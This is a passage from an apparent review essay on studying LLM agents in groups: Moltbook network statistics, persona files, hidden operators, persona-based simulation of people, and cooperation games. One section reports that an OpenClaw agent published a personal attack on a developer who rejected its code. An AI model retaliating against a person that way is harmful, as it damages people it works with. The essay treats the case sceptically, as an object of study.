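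An agent could also respond strongly to the thread in front of it and return to its usual subjects in the next session. In Feng and colleagues' data, 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Commenters may be reacting to the hostility, or certain topics may provoke both hostile posts and hostile comments. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) likewise cautions that reply links show association, not causation. Researchers could test the effect of feedback directly by upvoting randomly chosen posts by agents whose files they control.

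### The network that forms

Moltbook agents rarely comment on the posts of agents that have commented on theirs. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) drew a link from one agent to another whenever the first commented on the second's post. Among 22,620 agents and 68,207 links, only 1.1% of links went both ways, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. Feng and colleagues report 2.9% in a larger dataset. Li and colleagues found that a handful of agents were highly influential on any given day, but which agents these were changed from day to day.

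These patterns don't necessarily reflect unsociable dispositions. About 86% of first contacts came from comments on new posts with few votes, as one would expect if agents read the latest posts each time they wake. With tens of thousands of authors, an agent that reads this way will rarely meet the same author twice. In the formal model of interacting agents, this is a property of the exchange function, not the agents. The measure also excludes conversations in an agent's own thread, because replying there to a commenter doesn't count as commenting on that commenter's post. In the simulated worlds, where 50 agents could find each other again, some formed lasting pairs.

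*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of .43 between an agent's follower count and its karma, the platform's reputation score, and infers that agents seek out reliable peers. But a widely seen post could bring an agent both karma and followers without anyone judging whether the agent is reliable.

### Persona files that change

OpenClaw's default persona file includes an invitation for the agent to update it. If an agent does so after reading other agents' posts, part of its situation becomes part of its persona. Wilson and colleagues did not let their agents edit the file, so their experiment did not test this.

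*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes the best-known case. After Shambaugh rejected code from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, the agent published a long personal attack on him. Its persona file called it a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". The agent's anonymous operator claimed not to know when that line had appeared, and said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on.

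Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some of the file and the agent the rest. He gives a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it. Wilson and colleagues cite the case as documented personality drift, but without dated versions of the file nobody can tell who changed what. The attack also took place outside Moltbook, and an anecdote about one agent doesn't show how often agents rewrite their own files or what makes them do it.

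A small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026) gives more direct evidence of an edit's effects. The author changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive, let the agent accumulate memories, and then restored the original description. The agent did not return to its original behaviour. This is consistent with the results of memory swaps in simulated worlds, and it means that a developer who reverses a bad edit should also check the agent's memory.

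A changed file doesn't guarantee changed behaviour either. *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation in which 25 agents can revise their own profiles, treats these revisions only as changes in self-description. To show that behaviour has drifted, researchers would need to save each version of the file and test copies of the agent with the old and new versions on the same tasks.

### Hidden operators and unknown settings

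A person can tell an agent what to post, and the public record will show only the post. Ning Li tried to detect this human influence from timing, reasoning that an agent on a schedule posts regularly and that human intervention makes the timing less regular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

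The measure probably misses many autonomous agents, because an agent can wake on a schedule without posting every time. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. Over a long record, its score averages √(1 − p), so it has to post on more than three-quarters of wakings to score below 0.5. An agent that posts on 30% of them scores 0.84 with no human involved. Interruptions also raise the score. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours in its first week, and if that break counted as a gap, an agent that otherwise posted every four hours for ten days would score about 1.2.

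Li's main check on the method uses this shutdown, after which operators had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents posting had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, from which Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also attributes a high share of regular agents over the following days to automated agents resuming before their operators did. These explanations conflict, so the percentages are best read as describing posting rhythms.

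Li also traced the posts that made Moltbook famous, such as claims of consciousness and a crustacean-themed religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. But Li could classify only four of the six originators by timing, and if 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. The finding still weakens the posts as evidence of spontaneous behaviour, since nobody has shown that agents started them without human direction.

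Even if researchers could identify human direction perfectly, they still wouldn't know the agents' settings. Lee and colleagues note that outsiders can't determine the agents' autonomy or objectives because they can't see the prompts and incentives behind the posts. Two agents that write alike may have influenced each other, but they may also run on the same model with nearly identical files, or have the same owner. Security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per account, so a study of thousands of agents may contain far fewer independent cases.

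A forecaster can use stable regularities, such as the low rate of returned comments, without knowing what causes them, but the forecast then depends on the operators continuing to behave as they did. After the shutdown, anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06%. If this happened because operators did not reconnect the agents that wrote such posts, no test of the agents would have predicted it.

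## Where the comparison with humans fails

Researchers have borrowed most of their methods for studying agents from psychology. Some also use agents in place of people in surveys or experiments. The borrowed methods require only behaviour that researchers can observe repeatedly, whereas replacing people requires agents that respond as those particular people would. An agent could fail completely as a replacement for a person and still have a stable response function that researchers can use to predict what ten copies of it will do.

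Ferrarotti and colleagues favour the first use. They argue that social scientists have treated AI mainly as a tool for analysis or for simulating people, and should now study agents as social actors in their own right. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) makes a compatible argument against the second use, that models cannot simulate people in scenarios too far from their training data.

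The two uses partly overlap, because some of psychology's tools have human content built into them. Han and colleagues note that many psychological tasks rely on assumptions and cultural context that don't fully transfer to machines. A Big Five questionnaire is one such tool, but the Spearman-Brown formula has no human content and works just as well for measurements of machines.

### Human-like totals from different agents

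*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) bears on both uses. It repeated a large human experiment with agents in place of the participants. In each round, every player made one choice, to cooperate or defect, which applied to all its neighbours on a network. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and players otherwise earned nothing. One network was a lattice in which players had about four neighbours, and in the other they had between 2 and 16. In a second version of each, the program reshuffled the neighbours every round.

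Nine open models cooperated at very different rates. The researchers continued with the Llama 4 model that came closest to the human average on the lattice, so some of the later agreement with human results comes from that choice. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the two fixed networks ended up with similar levels. The table shows how often individual players cooperated, with the spread given as the standard deviation across players.

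| Network | People: average | People: spread | Agents: average | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | .368 | .170 | .291 | .069 |
| Uneven | .405 | .158 | .314 | .148 |
| Lattice, reshuffled | .292 | .209 | .238 | .047 |
| Uneven, reshuffled | .322 | .209 | .361 | .089 |

The agents differed less from one another than people did in all four cases, but only slightly less on the fixed uneven network. Since they all ran on one model, their differences on that network probably come from their positions, as an agent with two stubborn neighbours faces a different game from one with sixteen. Someone who saw only the results might attribute these differences to personality.

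The agents also followed different rules from people. People's chance of cooperating rose roughly in a straight line with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and the line depended on their own last move. The agents' responses were often steeper and less regular. On the lattice, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some measures closer to the human data, but this mismatch remained.

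As replacements for people, these agents reproduce the rough course of cooperation for the wrong reasons. A policy that works by changing how people react to their neighbours could affect the agents differently. But when Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times, they got nearly the same response curves each time. A forecaster of agents needs those curves, and it doesn't matter that no human behaves that way.

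*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds a similar division in earlier research. Models tend to look human in aggregate, but they become more deterministic as they become more capable. If this trend continues, newer models will be worse substitutes for a varied population but easier to predict as agents.

### What a fixed persona leaves out

People who build simulated populations usually give each member a fixed persona. Tamunotonye Harry and Yuanyuan Feng argue in *Personas Are Not People* that this can't work for behaviour that depends on context. In their example, a city tests the wording of a flood warning on simulated residents. A real resident may ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. A persona that includes "distrusts authorities" predicts that every version of the warning will fail, and one that omits it predicts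 that every version will work.

They write a person's behaviour in a context as

Y = f(τ, I, X) + ε,

where τ stands for the person's stable attributes, X for the situation and ε for noise. I is the identity that the situation calls up, such as parent or employee, along with the norms attached to it. The same person can be careful with colleagues and joke with friends because a different identity is active.

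The argument concerns what remains of a person's response after subtracting that person's average and the average response to the context. Harry and Feng split this remainder into two parts,

R = m + Δ.

The first, m, is predictable from a person's general type and demographics. The second, Δ, is specific to the individual. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same profile, and people with that profile typically take a city text message less seriously than others do. Ann takes it one point more seriously than is typical for the profile, and Bob one point less. A simulation that has only the profile gives both the typical response. Over many such pairs, its output is uncorrelated with Δ, however good the model is.

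The proof needs two main assumptions. The persona must contain no information about Δ beyond the person's type and demographics. The context in which researchers observe the person must not contain any either, which is reasonable when an experimenter assigns contexts at random but doubtful when people choose their own. If small amounts of information leak through, the covariance between the simulation's output and Δ can be at most

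4M²√((ε₁ + ε₂)/2),

where M is the largest possible size of either quantity and ε₁ and ε₂ measure the two leaks. This limit is loose. A leak equivalent to a correlation of only .2 gives a limit of about .4M², and no covariance can exceed M² anyway.

The proof depends mostly on the first assumption. If a persona contains nothing about how Ann differs from Bob, no program that reads it can tell them apart. But a fixed persona can still include a line such as "ignores texts from the city but listens to neighbours". Harry and Feng accept that the proof would not apply to a persona built from someone's own responses across contexts. The limit therefore applies to a fixed persona only when its writer doesn't know how the people differ.

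The same reasoning applies to their alternative, in which a separate step picks an identity for each situation and the model acts it out. That step uses the person's fixed attributes, a fixed set of possible identities and the situation. By their own rule, a system still counts as fixed-persona if its extra steps use only the persona and the situation. If the set of identities is considered part of the persona, the alternative could therefore be described as a fixed-persona system too. It may still help a model use the information it has about a person, but it doesn't add any.

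The first step of the proof establishes that the response of an agent with a fixed persona depends only on the model, the persona, the context and random noise. This helps forecasters because a developer controls the model and the persona and can repeat the context. The proof does not cover agents with a growing memory, although Harry and Feng expect a similar argument to apply.

### The Reddit and advertising tests

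Harry and Feng first tested the designs on the data from *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, which contain three posts from different communities by each of 1,667 Reddit users. That study reported that 72% to 74% of the variance in 26 traits was within persons, and attributed most of it to context.

Noise alone would give almost the same figure. If every post received a random score, the average of a user's three posts would still vary, with a third of the variance of a single post. Mistaking that variation for real differences between users would give a between-person share of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 25%, and a within-person share of 75%. The study acknowledges that its between-person figure is probably too high. It argues against noise partly because the shares are so similar across traits, but noise would also make them similar, at about 25% for every trait.

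After correcting for this, Harry and Feng put the between-person share for the Big Five at about 1%. The other 99% can't all be attributed to context, because GPT-4o scored the traits from features of each post, and when it used two different sets of features, its scores for the same trait correlated at only .06 on average. Some of the variation is real, since posts in a depression forum scored higher on neuroticism, for example. But diary studies find much larger stable differences between people.

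The table compares the simulated users with the real ones. The last column shows how well each design tracked the responses specific to each person.

| Design | Variance between people | Correlation with Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 1% | |
| Fixed persona | 91% | .026 |
| Fixed persona, context mentioned | 80% | .025 |
| Identity chosen for each context | 29% | .004 |

The new design's average came closest to the real share, but that average includes −25% for neuroticism. A true share can't be negative, though the correction for noise can produce a negative estimate. The design matched extraversion almost exactly and gave 49% to 59% for the other three traits. None of the designs captured what was specific to a person. If the real scores are mostly noise, there may have been little to capture, and a simulation could match the 1% by adding noise.

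The second test used a published survey in which 829 Black adults in the United States each rated one of four advertisements for a clinical trial. People with high or low trust in the healthcare system rated the blood pressure theme lower, relative to another theme, than people with moderate trust did. Harry and Feng checked whether each design reproduced the direction of six such differences. The fixed persona matched five, but adding one sentence about the advertisement's theme reduced this to none. The new design matched two, fewer than the three that guessing would match on average.

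Their design reproduced the general effect of trust, with average appeal rising from 2.41 among distrustful simulated respondents to 3.42 among trusting ones. But they had programmed it to call up a sceptical identity more often when trust was low, so this result followed largely from the programming. The fixed persona's drop from five matches to none is more informative, because it shows that a simulation can agree with human data through an accident of wording.

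*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* also calls language models "state-blind". Three models answered 127 questions from users described in the prompt as, for example, distressed or driven, and gave them much the same replies. Harry and Feng cite this as evidence that models with personas miss changes driven by context. However, the models were answering those users rather than playing them, so the result concerns how models adapt to an audience.

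### Predicting one person's answers

Better evidence on replacing individuals comes from people who answered the same questions twice. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analysed 49 questions from a survey of 2,058 people, with about four weeks between the two rounds. From each answer they subtracted the average answer to that question. They then divided the variance of what was left into three parts:

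- 6.4% was a stable tendency to answer higher or lower than other people across all questions.
- 54.8% was stable but specific to the person and the question.
- 38.8% was noise that changed between the two rounds.

The second part resembles an if-then pattern, with questions in place of situations. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it. That is about what a single noisy answer should recover, since 54.8/(54.8 + 37.5) is 59%. (The 37.5 leaves out a small shift in each person's overall level.) GPT-4.1-mini, given a persona built from the person's other answers, recovered about 10%.

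Surrogates can still look accurate. Measured by closeness to each person's actual answers, the model did 89.0% as well as the person's own repeated answers. But predicting that each person would give the average answer of the other participants did 92.6% as well. This baseline beat the models in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. It has an advantage because it uses human answers to the same question the model has to predict. Even so, a score of 89% isn't enough to show that a model has captured anything about an individual if a method that ignores individual differences does better.

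Richer personas helped a little. In a second dataset, the model explained 0.1% of the variance in people's departures from the average with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full survey record. Further training on human answers made two models worse at predicting the part of an answer specific to the person and question. In one case, it widened the spread of answers nearly to the human level but made predictions for individuals less accurate.

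Results also differed by topic. The model recovered about a quarter of the variation specific to person and question on ten questions about support for policies, but about 1% on 29 questions outside that task. One explanation is that the personas contained relevant information only for the policy questions. That would fit Harry and Feng's proof if the proof is about missing information. It would also mean that a fixed persona can capture some individual responses when it contains the right facts.

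But missing information may be only part of the problem. A simple statistical model that used the same survey records and learned from other people's answers to each question explained 9.0%, compared with 4.4% for the language model.

None of this affects the use of psychology's tools on agents. To predict how ten agents will share a budget, a developer doesn't need any of them to resemble a particular person. That resemblance does matter when a developer writes a persona for each member of a real committee to predict how the committee will vote.

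### Traits, instructions and familiar experiments

When a persona changes what an agent does, the agent may have acquired something like a trait, or it may be following an instruction. An instruction should affect the behaviour it mentions, while a trait should also affect behaviour that the persona doesn't mention. In the team experiments, describing a disagreeable persona with politer adjectives removed much of the damage it caused, which suggests that the agents were partly following the persona's wording as an instruction.

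*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports contrary evidence. The researchers invented a trait, a preference for uncertain outcomes, described it to DeepSeek V4 Flash, and then asked the model to make 17 unrelated choices. The description shifted the log odds of its answers by .89, enough to raise a 50% probability to 71%. On nine questions about taste, such as fonts and colour schemes, the shift was 1.02. A version of the trait with a restricted scope caused a shift of only about .2.

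The model was therefore doing more than following an instruction about risk. That doesn't make the result a trait in the human sense. If people's liking for risk and their taste in fonts go together, they do so for reasons that researchers can study in people, whereas the model seems to infer what sort of character would fit a short description. A developer who writes "agreeable" in a persona should expect effects on behaviour that the persona doesn't mention, and can't assume that they will match the correlations found in people.

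Another problem is that models' training data includes descriptions of famous experiments and their results, so a model can reproduce the human result because it recognises the experiment. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried to prevent this by calling the two choices "green" and "brown" instead of "cooperate" and "defect".

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge which of several lines matches another after hearing everyone else give an obviously wrong answer. They go along with the group in about a third of trials. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B does so in 83% of trials when the prompt names the experiment, and never when the prompt sets the same task without naming it. When strings of invented symbols replace the lines and the prompt names the experiment, the model goes along with the group in 39% of trials.

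The model therefore has no general tendency to follow a majority on easy questions of this kind. Recognition isn't the only explanation, since the name of a conformity experiment is also a hint about what to do. But the version without the name is the better guide to how agents will act in a working group, where nobody mentions an experiment.

Adding a persona can also reveal that a model recognises the experiment. When Llama 3.3 70B has a persona that "values group harmony highly" and knows the experiment's name, it conforms in 46% of trials with lines but in only 4% with invented symbols. A researcher who ran only the version with lines could easily conclude that agreeableness makes this model conform. With the same persona, gpt-oss-120B's rate falls only from 97% to 86%, so the persona has a more general effect on that model. But the persona mentions group harmony, so it could be working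 as an instruction to agree.

Even when agents behave as people do in an unfamiliar setting, the cause may differ. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) placed eight agents in two arbitrary groups and had them hand out points for ten rounds. Conformity to the behaviour they had observed explained their favouritism better than group identity did. The agents extended that behaviour to strangers with the same group label, though in models that could track reputations, a stranger's individual reputation could override it. The effect grew as the history lengthened, then levelled off. This matters for prediction because agents that copy what they see would behave differently if the history showed generosity to outsiders.

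### Repetition and direct measurement

In some respects, psychology's methods suit agents better than people. A psychologist studying how a warning affected a child can't observe the same child at the same moment without the warning. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Ferrarotti and colleagues note that it is less severe for agents, because researchers can change a prompt and replay the interaction.

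Researchers can also look for traits inside the model instead of inferring them from behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started with 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". For each trait, it used some prompts that encouraged the trait and others that discouraged it, and collected 2,400 responses of each kind. It then subtracted the model's average internal activations for the second set of responses from those for the first. The result is a direction that researchers can use to measure how strongly other text shows the trait.

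Such a direction in the model's activations comes from responses to instructions, so it doesn't settle whether a prompted trait is only an instruction, but it could help. If a persona moves the activations in the same direction during tasks that the persona doesn't mention, its effect carries over from one situation to another. Researchers can't make a comparable measurement on people in a field setting such as a summer camp.

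### How groups of agents differ from groups of people

Five differences between agents and people affect how predictable their groups are.

A group of identical copies is harder to predict than a group of people before anyone has tested a member, and easier afterwards. Suppose the members don't influence one another, and a forecaster thinks each is equally likely to be the kind that overdraws a shared budget 10% of the time or the kind that does so 50% of the time. In a group of 100 people, each independently one kind or the other, the best forecast is 30 overdrafts, and the typical error is about 5 because individual differences largely cancel out. A group of 100 copies is all one kind, so a mistake about one copy applies to every member. The total will be near 10 or near 50, and the same forecast will miss by about 20. After enough tests of a single copy, the typical error falls to between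 3 and 5.

**Fixed weights** mostly make prediction easier. People learn during an experiment, so a response measured in the first week may be out of date by the tenth. An agent with fixed weights gives the same probabilities whenever its input is the same. But when a developer changes the model, every agent in the group changes on the same day, which hardly ever happens to a group of people. Ferrarotti and colleagues also ask whether behaviour that arises among agents could reshape their trained personas over time, a kind of group learning that would happen while the models stay fixed.

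**Erasable memory** makes experiments easier, but it also makes the amount of history each agent sees a setting, which it isn't in human groups. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma the agents could see, without letting them reason before choosing. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with one remembered round, 59% with ten and 25% with eighty. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B almost always cooperated, however many rounds they saw. A developer who tests GPT-OSS-20B with a short memory and deploys it with a long one would greatly overestimate how much the group cooperates.

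Shared training data makes different models behave more alike, so results from one model predict another's behaviour better than results from one person predict a stranger's. It also makes agents more likely to make the same mistakes. If they always err together, a majority vote loses the accuracy it would gain from independent agents. Models' familiarity with published experiments also makes tests based on those experiments less reliable for predicting behaviour in new situations.

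A group is easier to predict when its agents cooperate by default, but a forecaster can't assume that they do. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) ran 540 agents on three models in groups of four that drew on a common stock. Afterwards, the agents stated how much they would take for each amount the others might take. On each model, between 92% and 100% of the agents were of the same conditionally cooperative type, and none was a free rider. Human samples in a related game contain about 30% free riders.

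Downes and colleagues suggest that models cooperate because they learned by predicting text and have never had anything at stake. Their experiment can't test this well. The program granted every request in full, and no agent's withdrawals affected another, so agents had nothing to gain from free riding. The agents on each model were also copies without contrasting personas, so their uniformity is unsurprising.

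More surprisingly, some agents took too little to survive. In one condition, each agent started with a reserve of 50 and paid 20 in each of eight periods, so it had to withdraw at least (160 − 50)/8, or 13.75, per period. Between 22% and 32% of the agents went bankrupt, depending on the model, although taking more would have harmed nobody. Downes and colleagues think the agents were following the cooperative story in the prompt instead of the payoffs.

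Agents' default level of cooperation varies widely between experiments. In *M-CARE* (2026), two small models cooperated with each other in every round, but agents running on Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 52.8% of rounds. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models trained to reason at length cooperated less than ordinary ones in games where players contribute to a common fund. In three of the four networks tested by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, the agents cooperated less than people did. Agents in simulated teams rarely disagree in conversation, but they may still defect when a game rewards it.
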